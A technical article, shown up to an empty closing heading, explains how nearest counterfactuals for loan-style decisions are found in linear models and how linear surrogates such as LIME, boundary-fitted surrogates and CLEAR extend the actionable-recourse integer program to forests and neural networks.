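# Linear approximations of non-linear models in the search for nearest counterfactuals

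## Nearest counterfactuals and why linear models make them easy to find

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to a decision model would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise. The nearest counterfactual is the smallest such change. Machine learning researchers apply the idea mostly to decisions about people, such as lending, hiring and bail, where a model computes a score from a person's data and the decision depends on whether the score passes a threshold. A linear model multiplies each item of data by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a short formula often gives the nearest counterfactual. Random forests and neural networks have no such formula, so many methods replace all or part of the model with a linear approximation and search that instead. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the change it finds also works on the real model, how far that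 change is from the true nearest one, whether robustness guarantees carry over, and whether an exact search was feasible anyway.

### What counts as nearest

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant a loan. Her data are a list x of numbers, called features, such as her income, savings, age and number of credit cards. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the bank to send her a notice giving the principal reason for the refusal, but *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) points out that such a notice may contain nothing she can act on. Recourse, a change she could make that would get the loan approved, would be more useful to her, and she would presumably want the smallest such change.

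Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, write the search for it as a constrained minimisation. In lightly adapted notation, with x′ for the altered data and h for the model's score:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≥ 0, x′ plausible, and x′ − x in A(x)

The distance d has to put features on a common scale, because a change in dollars can't be compared directly with a change in the number of credit cards. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) divide each numerical change by the range of its feature and count any change of category as 1. Their distance is a weighted sum of the number of features changed, the average change and the largest single change, with weights that the user sets. Different weights can give the same person a different nearest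 counterfactual on the same model.

The condition h(x′) ≥ 0 requires the decision to flip, since the bank refuses anyone who scores below zero. It is the only part of the problem that involves the model, so all the difficulty with forests and networks comes from it.

Plausibility rules out data that could not describe anyone, such as a record listing half a credit card. The action set A(x) contains the changes allowed for the person described by x. It excludes any change to her age. She can gain a doctorate but not lose one, so the set depends on whether she already has one.

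The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. If every feature can vary freely and continuously, the nearest counterfactual lies on this boundary. A score of zero counts as approval here, so a refused applicant has a closest approved point. An approved applicant has no closest refused point, because there is always another refused point slightly closer. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of counting the boundary as part of both sides.

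Validity and coverage measure how well a search method performs on a group of people. Validity is the share of the method's proposed changes that flip the real model's decision. Coverage is the share of people for whom the method returns a counterfactual. A method that answers only after checking that the change flips the decision can have perfect validity and still return no counterfactual for many applicants.

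### The formula for a linear model

A linear model has the score h(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature. A refused applicant's shortfall is s = −h(x). A change a to her data adds w·a to the score, whatever her starting point. The change flips the decision exactly when w·a ≥ s, so the search can replace the model with this one inequality.

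What remains is to find the smallest a that satisfies it. Suppose first that all changes are allowed. For any way of measuring the size of a change (a norm, in the mathematical term) there is a matching measure of the weights, the dual norm ‖w‖*, which is the largest gain in score that a change of size 1 can produce. A change of size r therefore gains at most r·‖w‖*. She needs a gain of s, so r cannot be less than s/‖w‖*, and a move of exactly that length in the best direction is enough:

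least distance = s / ‖w‖*

Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form of this kind to project a point onto a plane under any norm, and Otto and colleagues prove the result for counterfactuals. For Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w, and the nearest counterfactual is the foot of the perpendicular from the applicant to the boundary. For distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

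Suppose the score is 2·income + savings − 4, with both features in rescaled units, and the applicant has income 0.5 and savings 1. Her score is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, a shortfall of 2.

| Distance | Dual norm of the weights (2, 1) | Least distance | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √5 ≈ 2.236 | 0.894 | income +0.8, savings +0.4 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 2 | 1 | income +1 |
| Largest single change | 3 | 0.667 | income and savings +0.667 each |

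(Readers who check the Euclidean case against the appendix of Ustun and colleagues will find the norm squared in one lemma. Dividing by the square gives 2/5 here, which is the multiple of the weights that she has to add to her data. The distance is 2/√5.)

When distance is the sum of absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual changes only the feature with the largest weight, because a unit of change there shifts the score most. Otto and colleagues note that when several features tie for the largest weight, other counterfactuals are equally near. Such short advice is attractive, but the best direction depends on the weights and not on the person, so every applicant whom this model refuses can receive the same instruction, to raise her income, with only the amount differing. Advice can be fitted to the individual only through the distance or the action set.

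The formula can account for some of that without becoming harder to compute. If savings cannot change, she drops its weight from w and computes the dual norm of the remaining weights. If a unit of income is three times as hard to gain as a unit of savings, she divides each weight by the difficulty of changing its feature. This gives 2/3 for income and 1 for savings, so savings becomes the better feature to change.

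The formula also applies to some models that don't look linear. Logistic regression passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. Because the curve always rises, a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the score. A bank that approves applicants at a predicted repayment probability of 50 per cent has a score threshold of 0. Raising the required probability to 80 per cent raises the score threshold to about 1.39 and adds the same amount to each applicant's shortfall. The formula works for linear support vector machines too, since they separate two classes with a flat boundary. These models remain common where regulators want decisions that staff can document and explain. Otto and colleagues observe that banks often face restrictions on non-linear predictors.

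When features have upper and lower limits, the nearest counterfactual no longer has a closed form, but it is still easy to find. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) explains that the search over a linear model is a linear program if distance is a weighted sum of absolute changes, and a convex quadratic program if it is Euclidean. Standard solvers routinely handle both. The search is harder when some features can take only discrete values.

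### Whole steps and the integer program

Suppose the applicant's income can rise only in steps of 0.75, say because her pay scale has grades. The sum-of-absolute-changes answer, income +1, is then impossible. Rounding it down to +0.75 leaves her score at −0.5, so she is still refused. Rounding it up to +1.5 gets her the loan with a total change of 1.5. But raising income by 0.75 and savings by 0.5 adds 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 to her score, exactly the shortfall, with a total change of 1.25. Rounding misses this answer because it adjusts only income. Rounding the Euclidean answer also fails, because income +0.8 becomes +0.75 and, with savings at +0.4, the score is 0.1 short.

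With two features anyone can find the better combination by hand. With sixteen features and hundreds of values for some of them, the combinations run far beyond listing, and the natural tool is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Ustun and colleagues built one for linear classifiers, which later papers call AR, for actionable recourse. For each feature j that the person can change, the user lists a grid of permitted changes: zero, and then a_j1, a_j2 and so on. Every non-zero entry gets an indicator variable v_jk, equal to 1 if the person makes that change and 0 if not, and a further indicator u_j equals 1 if the feature stays as it is. Features that cannot change get no variables. The solver then minimises the cost under four constraints:

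- Cost: the total is the sum of c_jk·v_jk over all features and grid entries, where c_jk is the price of entry k for feature j, which the user computes beforehand.
- Flip: the sum of w_j·a_j is at least s, so the new score reaches zero.
- Value: a_j is the sum of a_jk·v_jk, which ties the size of each change to the chosen grid entry.
- Choice: u_j plus all the v_jk of that feature equals 1, so each feature takes exactly one entry or stays put.

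All four are linear in the variables, and the first still lets costs follow any curve because the program contains only a table of them. Ustun and colleagues prefer to measure cost in percentiles of the population, partly because a percentile does not depend on the feature's units. With their maximum percentile shift, an optimal cost of 0.25 means that every permitted action that succeeds moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. The indicators also make logical rules easy to add. For example, to let a person alter at most one feature in a group, the user requires the sum of (1 − u_j) over that group to be at most 1.

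A solver can prove that its answer is the nearest counterfactual without trying every combination of changes. In the example, it first drops the requirement that income change in steps. The best answer to this easier problem has a distance of 1, so no answer to the real problem can have a distance below 1. That answer uses an income change that the steps forbid. A permitted change must be either at most 0.75 or at least 1.5, so the solver splits the problem into those two cases. In the first, the nearest solution changes income by 0.75 and savings by 0.5, for a distance of 1.25. In the second, the income change alone adds 1.5. Both answers respect the steps, so the minimum is 1.25. Solvers repeat this splitting and bounding on a large scale, and how much of it they need depends on how closely the easier problem approximates the real one. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *Mixed-Integer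 Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* that this closeness often predicts difficulty better than the number of variables or constraints does.

In the 2019 experiments of Ustun and colleagues, the commercial solver CPLEX 12.8 solved AR's program in under 0.1 seconds for each case on a 2.6 GHz processor, although one feature in their credit data had 3,420 grid values. Each run either found an optimal action or proved that no action in the set would flip the decision.

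The lowest-cost action may not suit the applicant, so AR can also produce a list of alternatives, called a *flipset*. After each solution, it adds a constraint that forbids changing exactly that combination of features, then solves again. In the example, if savings can rise by as much as 2, the first item is the mixture at 1.25, the second is two steps of income at 1.5, and the third is raising savings alone by 2. A fourth attempt finds no solution, so the list is complete. For one person in the credit data, the options included raising the most recent payment from $0 to $790, or raising it to $515 and increasing the number of zero-balance months in the last six from one to two. Each item assumes that all other features stay the same. If another feature changes unfavorably while the applicant makes the listed changes, the model may reject her again.

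### Proof that no change will do

The other possible output is an infeasibility certificate, which is harder to get from other methods. It proves that the applicant has no recourse from this model within her action set. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove this, because it may have missed an action that would work.

For a linear model, it can be very easy to prove that no permitted change is enough. Suppose her income can rise by at most 0.75 and her savings by at most 0.25. Each feature contributes to the score separately, so she gains the most by moving each to its more favourable limit. That gains 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, but she needs 2. The check takes one multiplication per feature. By the same reasoning, if each feature has its own interval of permitted changes and a grid includes both ends of every interval, the grid contains the change with the largest gain. The program will then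 declare a case infeasible only when the continuous problem is infeasible too.

A grid can still raise the cost a little. Starting from the true optimum, she can move each feature to the next grid value in the direction that helps her score. The decision stays flipped, and no feature moves by more than one gap. If cost is proportional to Euclidean distance, the increase is at most the constant of proportionality times the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, so a finer grid lowers this bound. Ustun and colleagues also give a version with continuous variables and no grid, but it accepts only linear costs, which excludes their percentile-based costs.

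A certificate that a person has no recourse is reliable only if the action set is accurate. An analyst who caps income growth too low will issue certificates to people who do have recourse. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend loose limits, so that a drastic change appears as a very difficult option instead of being excluded. They also point out that everyone has recourse if a linear model uses only features that people can change without restriction and does not give everyone the same decision, so nobody needs to run the program in that case.

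Certificates are most useful when auditing a model's decisions about many people. Ustun and colleagues trained a series of logistic regressions on 30,000 credit card holders, each with a heavier penalty that pushes weights to zero, and solved the program for every person each model rejected. Test error barely changed. Everyone had recourse under light penalties, but a growing number had none as the penalty increased, and the median change needed by those who still had recourse rose from 20 percentiles to 39. The researchers traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo, and suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults. A heuristic search could not have distinguished people without recourse from people for whom the search had failed.

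*Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still describes AR by the same features: a globally optimal action, a certificate when no such action exists, and flipsets.

### Where forests and networks break the argument

All of this depends on one property of linear models, which is that an extra unit of income adds the same amount to the score regardless of who earns it or what else has changed. Forests and networks lack this property in different ways.

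A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and returns the value at the end of the path. A random forest averages the votes or scores of many such trees. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) explain that this divides the space of inputs into boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and that the forest's output is constant inside each box. The slope there is therefore zero in every direction, and a small rise in income changes nothing until it crosses a boundary, where the score may jump. Putting zero weights into the formula divides the shortfall by zero, and a method that follows slopes has no direction to move in. The nearest counterfactual is still easy to describe, as the closest point of the closest approving box, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the forest.

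Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it is not (the unit is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear model. The weights of that model depend on the pattern, and twenty units allow up to about a million patterns. The nearest counterfactual may lie in a region whose weights bear little relation to those at the applicant's position.

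Adding a single non-linear unit can make the formula's recommendation fail or overshoot. Suppose we subtract 2·max(0, income − 1) from the earlier score, so that income above 1 doesn't raise the score any further. At the applicant's position, the weights are still 2 and 1 and the shortfall is still 2, so the formula still recommends income +1. But following it leaves her score at −1, and the bank refuses her again. The true nearest counterfactual, by the sum of absolute changes, raises income by 0.5 and savings by 1, for a total change of 1.5. If the unit instead adds 4·max(0, income − 1), the recommendation works, but it raises her income by 1 when 0.667 would have been enough. The slopes at her starting point are identical in both networks and in the linear model, so we can't tell from them which case she is in.

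An early response was to repeat the linear step. *DeepFool* (2015), a method for finding small changes that mislead image classifiers, replaces the network with the linear model that matches its value and slope at the current point, projects the point perpendicularly onto that model's decision boundary, and repeats from there until the network's decision flips. Repetition corrects for a first step that falls short, but it gives only an estimate of the least distance, without proof that no closer counterfactual exists.

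Later work uses the phrase "linear approximation" for three different operations. The first is fitting a surrogate, a separate linear model that imitates the real one. LIME, for example, fits one to the model's outputs on random points around an input. AR can search a surrogate, but Ustun and colleagues warned in 2019 that the certificate would then no longer apply to the real model. The second is an exact encoding, which rewrites a ReLU network, without approximating it, as linear constraints plus a 0-or-1 variable for each unit. The third is a linear relaxation, which replaces those variables with inequalities that allow every behaviour of the network and some that it does not have, so Mohammadi and colleagues use it to compute bounds on the units and use an exact encoding to search for the counterfactual.

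## The case for searching a local linear surrogate

A neural network's score is often nearly linear among people who differ only slightly from one applicant, though it can be far from linear across a whole population. An analyst can therefore fit a linear model to that small neighbourhood and search it for the nearest counterfactual with existing tools for linear models. Ustun and colleagues suggested this in 2019 to extend AR to non-linear classifiers. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju relied on it in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) for ROAR, their method for finding recourse that survives changes to the model. They solve their problem for linear models only, but argue that the procedure generalises because the local behaviour of a non-linear model "can be approximated well by fitting a local linear model".

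A linear approximation of a smooth score is most reliable close to the applicant's position. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, a straight line that matches the score and slope at that position is wrong by at most M·r²/2 at distance r, so halving the distance cuts the maximum error to a quarter. An applicant just below the threshold needs only a small change to reach it, so the approximation is most accurate for the people whom such a change could help. For a ReLU network, the approximation is exact until the change crosses into a region where a different set of units is active.

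### From a person's data to an action

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, joined AR to LIME and called the result AR-LIME. The analyst takes these steps:

1. Generate N altered copies of the applicant's data.
2. Query the real model for its output on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the applicant.
4. Fit a linear regression to the outputs with those weights, keeping at most K features.
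5. Pass the coefficients to AR, along with the applicant's action set and costs.
6. Return the action that AR finds.

The first four steps are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced as a way to explain individual predictions. It looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum runs over the samples z. The real model's output on a sample is f(z), and D(x, z) is the sample's distance from the applicant. Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, which makes K a hard limit. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) starts from the same objective and includes the original data point in the samples.

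Ribeiro and colleagues worked mainly with text and images. They generated samples by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and g takes a list of ones and zeros that records what is left. This input doesn't suit AR, which multiplies each coefficient by a change in a feature. For recourse, the analyst has to vary the features themselves and express the coefficients in the units of the action set. AR also needs an intercept, because it determines the applicant's distance from approval under the surrogate.

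### Choosing the neighbourhood

The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A sample at distance σ gets 37 per cent of the weight of a sample at the applicant's position, and a sample at twice that distance gets less than 2 per cent.

The earlier applicant has income 0.5 and savings 1, and a network computes her score as 2·income + savings − 4 + 4·max(0, income − 1). Her nearest counterfactual, by the sum of absolute changes, raises income by 0.667. If the analyst spreads a very large number of samples evenly over a wide area around her, the surrogate's coefficient on income is the average slope over the weighted samples, which is 2 plus 4 times the share of the weight that lies above income 1. The coefficient on savings stays at 1, so the surrogate's nearest counterfactual always raises income alone.

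| Kernel width σ | Coefficient on income | Recommended rise in income | Real score afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.01 | 1.00 | 1.97 | approved |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 0.84 | 1.05 | approved |
| 0.75 | 2.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | approved |
| 1 | 2.96 | 0.54 | −0.75 | refused |

The narrowest kernel reproduces the slope at her starting point, so it overshoots. A width of 0.75 includes enough of the steeper part to give almost exactly the right answer, but a width of 1 includes too much. The best width depends on the distance to the decision boundary, which the analyst doesn't know before the search.

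Sampling from a wider neighbourhood also helps with forests. A forest's score is constant inside each box, so it has no slope there, but a regression on samples from several boxes reflects the jumps between them. If the score jumps by J when income passes some threshold, the coefficient on income is J times the density of the weighted samples at that threshold. If the kernel is much narrower than the applicant's box, the coefficient is about zero.

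### Samples, features and targets

Each sample requires one query to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) timed AR-LIME on small neural networks in their paper on *CARLA*, a software library for comparing recourse methods. It took an average of 1.6 seconds with census data and 0.55 seconds with credit data.

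With too few samples, the coefficients vary from run to run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies random sampling around the input as one source of uncertainty in LIME, although Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples have little weight. Recourse is more sensitive to this variation than explanation is. When recourse minimizes the sum of absolute changes and two features nearly tie for the largest coefficient, a second run can switch which feature the same applicant is advised to change. Narrowing the kernel makes the problem worse because most samples then have almost no weight.

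The limit K is there because human readers can't take in hundreds of coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues select K features with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit those K by least squares. AR can handle a long list of coefficients, and a small K can exclude useful features. The lasso may select age, which the applicant can't change, and drop a feature that she could change. AR then won't recommend changing the dropped feature, because its coefficient is zero. Ustun and colleagues proposed approximating the boundary "in actionable space", and an analyst who varies only the features that the applicant can change won't use up any of the K on features that she can't.

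The regression also needs a target, which in LIME can be either the model's probability or a 0-or-1 label. Outsiders can often get only labels, but these are informative only where the decision switches. If every nearby sample is a refusal, all the coefficients are zero and AR has nothing to search. Scores and probabilities still vary there. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so if a network ends in an S-shaped curve, undoing the curve and fitting the underlying score makes sense. The analyst must then convert the threshold to the score scale too. Sampling at the decision boundary instead of around the applicant is another way to deal with uninformative labels.

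### One linear model per group

Rawal and Lakkaraju also tried AR-KMeans, which fits linear models to groups of people rather than to each individual. It divides the dataset into k groups with k-means, which assigns each person to the group with the closest average. It then fits a logistic regression in each group to approximate the non-linear classifier, and gives AR the coefficients for the applicant's group. Rawal and Lakkaraju chose k by cross-validation, testing how well the fits predicted held-out data. At k = 1, the method fits a single linear model to the whole population.

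AR-LIME needs to query the model for every new applicant, and its samples can include combinations of features that no real person has, where the model's output may be arbitrary. AR-KMeans needs a representative dataset and one query for each person in it, after which it can handle any number of applicants without another query. The difference matters in a large audit. For 10,000 refused applicants, AR-LIME would need 50 million queries if it drew 5,000 samples for each.

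AR-KMeans is coarser, however, because everyone in a group shares one set of coefficients, even if the real model treats them differently. Two similar people on either side of a group border can receive quite different advice, and a recommended change can move someone into a group with different coefficients. If all members of a group receive the same decision, the regression has no variation in outcomes to fit.

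Local fits, however, are hard to combine into a summary of a whole population. Rawal and Lakkaraju built a model that required people who were not Caucasian to change twice as many features as Caucasians, then averaged AR-LIME's recommendations within each racial group. Only two of the ten participants who saw these averages noticed a bias, compared with 90 per cent of those who saw summaries from Rawal and Lakkaraju's own method, which searches directly for rules that cover whole groups.

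Both versions measure distance between people, either in the kernel or in the grouping, so both depend on how the analyst scales the features. Both also end by passing the coefficients to AR.

### What the linear step makes possible

The pipeline needs only the model's outputs, so it works even when a vendor keeps the model secret. Rawal and Lakkaraju ran the same procedure on neural networks, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Many competing methods need the model's gradients, so they can't be used on forests. Pawelczyk and colleagues list eleven methods, four of which work with any model. AR-LIME is the only one of those four that they list as controlling the direction of change, such as allowing education level to rise but not fall.

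AR's action sets, custom costs and flipsets carry over to a surrogate because they don't involve the model. For example, Ustun and colleagues propose a cost for flipsets based on the logarithm of the factor by which a change shrinks the share of people ahead of the applicant. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves that share and costs 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th costs 0.11. AR can minimise this cost over a surrogate as easily as over a true linear model. As Pawelczyk and colleagues describe it, the basic method of gradient descent on the input can't hold a feature fixed.

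The actions also tend to change few features. In the 2021 comparison by Pawelczyk and colleagues, AR-LIME was among the methods that changed the fewest, although most of its proposals for the neural networks failed to flip the decision.

A linear surrogate can also make harder versions of the recourse problem manageable. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation*, wanted recourse that stays valid after the records of any k of the n people in the training data are deleted. With 1,000 people and 10 deletions, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible retrained models. They instead estimate the effect of each deletion on the score and add up the k most harmful ones, so the computation for each candidate grows roughly in proportion to n. The estimate takes even less computation for a linear model, because the slopes don't have to be recalculated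 at every candidate. They therefore propose first approximating a non-linear model with LIME, which they call "a common practice in recourse literature", and then running their method on the surrogate.

For a non-linear model, the algorithm in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) still begins by fitting a linear approximation at the applicant's position, for example with LIME. The algorithm looks for the recourse with the best worst case over all models whose parameters lie within a distance α of the current ones. This problem is non-convex even for a linear model, so a solver that improves its answer step by step can stop at one that is not the best. But if α limits the sum of the absolute changes to the coefficients, the worst case for a linear model puts the entire change on a single coefficient. With d features and two directions,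 there are only 2d such models, and each leads to a convex problem. The 28 features in the paper's small-business loan data therefore give 56 problems. The paper states the result for every L^p limit with finite p, but the argument about a single coefficient holds only for p = 1. Under a Euclidean limit, the worst case generally spreads the change over many coefficients.

Their algorithm doesn't handle fixed or categorical features directly, and they suggest moving its answer to the nearest permitted values afterwards. Handling discrete constraints is therefore an advantage of AR's integer program that a linear surrogate alone doesn't provide.

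### Guarantees and hopes

AR keeps some of its guarantees when it searches a surrogate. The action it returns is permitted and the cost it reports is exact, because neither the set of permitted actions nor their costs depend on the model. The action is also the lowest-cost one on the grid that brings the surrogate's score to the threshold.

The action may not flip the real model's decision, and even if it does, a smaller change might have been enough. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's tests, the share of AR-LIME's recommendations that worked ranged from 0 to 99.7 per cent, depending on the model and the data. Kyaw and colleagues prove optimality only for generalised linear models, which pass a linear score through an increasing function, and report experiments for other models. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 27 recourse methods, includes surrogate-assisted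 optimisation as one of its six families. It describes this family as highly scalable, but says its validity depends entirely on the surrogate's local fidelity.

An analyst can measure that fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the applicant, and they suggest estimating the faithfulness on the samples and reporting it. For recourse, this average can mislead because it gives the most weight to the samples closest to the applicant, while AR's answer depends on the surrogate's accuracy where the action ends, which may be at the edge of the neighbourhood or beyond it.

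### Checking the answer on the real model

The simplest safeguard is to query the real model on the proposed result before giving it to anyone, and to try again if the decision has not flipped. Rawal and Lakkaraju describe several recourse methods, including AR, as versions of one loop: propose a change, query the classifier, and propose a more demanding change if the first one fails, until one succeeds or no candidates remain. AR succeeds at the first attempt on a linear model but may need several attempts on a surrogate.

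The analyst can find further candidates by testing the items in AR's own flipset in order of cost, or by adding a safety margin. In the example with σ = 1, the surrogate recommended raising income by 0.54, which left the real score at −0.75. If the analyst requires the surrogate's score to exceed the threshold by 0.25, the recommendation becomes 0.63 and still fails. A margin of 0.5 raises it to 0.71, so two extra queries are enough to find a valid change close to the true minimum of 0.667.

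A margin can't help when the recommended direction is wrong. In the earlier network where income above 1 adds nothing, a surrogate with a narrow kernel recommends income +1, and the score then stays at −1 however much further income rises. The analyst has to refit the surrogate at the new position, where the coefficient on income is zero and the coefficient on savings is still 1. AR therefore recommends raising savings by 1, and the bank approves the loan. The total change is 2, although 1.5 would have been enough. A few more queries would show that the applicant needs only half of the income increase, which gives the nearest counterfactual.

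Such trimming doesn't always reach the nearest counterfactual, because there may be a smaller change to quite different features that the search on the surrogate never found. If every attempt fails, the applicant gets no answer. She may still have recourse, since AR's infeasibility certificate covers only the surrogate.

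## The case for fitting the surrogate at the decision boundary

A counterfactual depends on where the model's decision switches, which may be far from the applicant, whereas LIME's coefficients mostly describe how the score changes close to her. Some researchers therefore look for a nearby point on the decision boundary and fit the linear surrogate to samples drawn around that point instead.

Fitting the surrogate at the decision boundary can help with the network that adds 4·max(0, income − 1) to the applicant's score. With samples centred on the applicant, the surrogate gave the right answer only at a kernel width of about 0.75. Her nearest counterfactual is at income 1.167 and savings 1, and around it the network's score is exactly 6·income + savings − 8. A surrogate fitted within 0.16 of that point recovers this formula. The formula gives her a current score of −4, so she would need to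 raise her income by 4/6, or 0.667, which is correct. Her real score is −2, but that error doesn't affect the advice.

### Why a narrower kernel is not enough

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argued that LIME's problem is where it samples, and that no kernel width fully solves it. LIME's software for tabular data draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, regardless of where the applicant is, so only the weights make the fit local. Features that matter across the whole population can then obscure features that matter only in her part of it.

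They showed this with a random forest trained on the half-moons dataset, a toy problem in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. LIME's straight-line boundaries had similar slopes for all three points tested, even though the forest's own boundary ran in a different direction near each point.

Narrowing the kernel concentrates the fit on the applicant's immediate surroundings, where the model's output may not change. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) set the width to 0.1 for a random forest trained on wine data, and every coefficient was zero because almost all the weight was on the point itself. Their own version of LIME avoids this problem by drawing samples at distances comparable to the width. But as the width shrinks, its coefficients approach the model's slopes at the applicant's position, which are also zero for a forest. At intermediate widths, the coefficients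 can depend on the width chosen. In *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), one feature's coefficient changed sign as the sampling region around a point shrank, so two analysts with different settings could tell the same person to move that feature in opposite directions.

Laugel and colleagues proposed starting instead with an algorithm called GrowingSpheres, which generates random points in a sphere around the person and widens the sphere until the model gives one of them a different decision from the person's. The analyst then samples uniformly from a ball around that point, labels the samples with the model's decisions and fits the linear surrogate to them. Because this ball is at the boundary, it can contain examples of both decisions.

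They tested the method on four datasets from the public UCI repository, using forests of 200 trees. The scores below measure how well each surrogate separates the two classes predicted by the forest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Fitted at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
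| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning LIME's width for each dataset closed little of the gap to the boundary fit, except on the half-moons data, where it closed nearly all of it (0.96 for tuned LIME against 0.97 for the boundary fit). Although this toy problem illustrates the argument best, it therefore gives the weakest numerical support for it.

### Fidelity at the person and fidelity at the boundary

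Laugel and colleagues fitted their surrogate around a boundary point but tested it around the person. Their measure, local fidelity, compares the surrogate with the model on points drawn uniformly from a ball centred on that person. In the UCI tests, the ball's radius was 5 per cent of the distance from the person to the furthest point in the data.

Such a test is informative only if the ball reaches the boundary. In the example above, the straight-line distance from the applicant to the boundary is 0.66. Within 0.5 of her, the network refuses everyone, so a surrogate that refused every applicant would agree with it perfectly there but be useless for recourse. The score in the table is undefined for such a ball because it requires points from both classes. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius too small to cover the boundary is a problem.

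For recourse, it matters more that the surrogate places the decision boundary correctly. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, found no single fidelity score that could compare methods fairly, since each method samples a different region. Instead, they moved from the original input in the direction indicated by each surrogate and measured how far they had to go before the real model's decision flipped.

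On artificial images of flowers, the average distance was 0.6 for the boundary-fitted surrogate, 1.0 for a version of LIME and 1.8 for a single linear model of the whole dataset. These are distances in a compressed representation of the images, because distances between raw pixels mean little. On photographs of celebrities, however, the two local methods nearly tied, at 2.0 and 2.1, although the LIME version explained only 33 per cent of the variation in the network's probabilities. A surrogate that matches those probabilities badly, and so has low fidelity in LIME's own terms, can evidently still point towards the boundary.

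### CLEAR and the predicted crossing

White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, built a test of this kind into the fitting. Their system, CLEAR, first changes each feature in regular steps while holding the others fixed, and records the smallest change that flips the real model's decision. It then generates 50,000 random points, queries the model on each, and selects about 200 near the person, balanced so that both decisions are well represented. It fits a regression to these points, with the constraint that the regression must reproduce the model's actual output for the person. The regression can include squared terms and interactions between features, so it isn't always linear in the person's data.

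Solving the regression for each feature gives a predicted crossing, which CLEAR compares with the one it found on the real model:

counterfactual fidelity error = |predicted change − true change|

For one person in a diabetes dataset, the regression predicted that the decision would flip if glucose fell by 0.512 in rescaled units. The true figure was 0.557, so the error was 0.045. If the errors are large, the analyst changes the settings, for example by allowing more terms, and fits the regression again. CLEAR can also add to the regression data the points where the decision actually flips, giving each ten times the weight of an ordinary point.

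White and d'Avila Garcez report that CLEAR's fidelity was on average over 40 per cent higher than LIME's in five case studies. Fidelity here means the share of crossings that the regression predicts with an error below 0.25, counting only crossings within the range of the training data. Without the true crossings in the regression, CLEAR averaged 62 per cent and LIME 20 per cent, a gain of about 42 percentage points, or three times as many accurate crossings. Adding the true crossings raises CLEAR's average to 79 per cent, but the regression is then tested on points it was fitted to.

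The comparison favours CLEAR in one respect, since LIME had no squared terms or interactions. CLEAR remained well ahead without them, though.

Conventional measures of fit hardly predicted the fidelity error. In one experiment on census data, CLEAR's regression explained 97 per cent of the variation in the network's output and classified 98 per cent of points correctly, but only 59 per cent of its predicted crossings had a fidelity error within 0.25. This is because the error in distance equals the error in the score divided by the slope. If the surrogate's probability is off by 0.08 and a unit of income raises it by 0.2, the predicted crossing is off by 0.4 units of income.

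CLEAR checks the surrogate only along each feature's axis, but the nearest counterfactual may change several features together. A regression can place the boundary correctly along every axis and still misplace it between the axes. AR could search a regression with squared terms, because it picks one grid entry per feature and the analyst can compute each entry's contribution beforehand. Interaction terms would need extra variables. CLEAR was also slow, taking 40 to 80 minutes for 100 people on a desktop computer of the time.

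### A plane between two clouds of points

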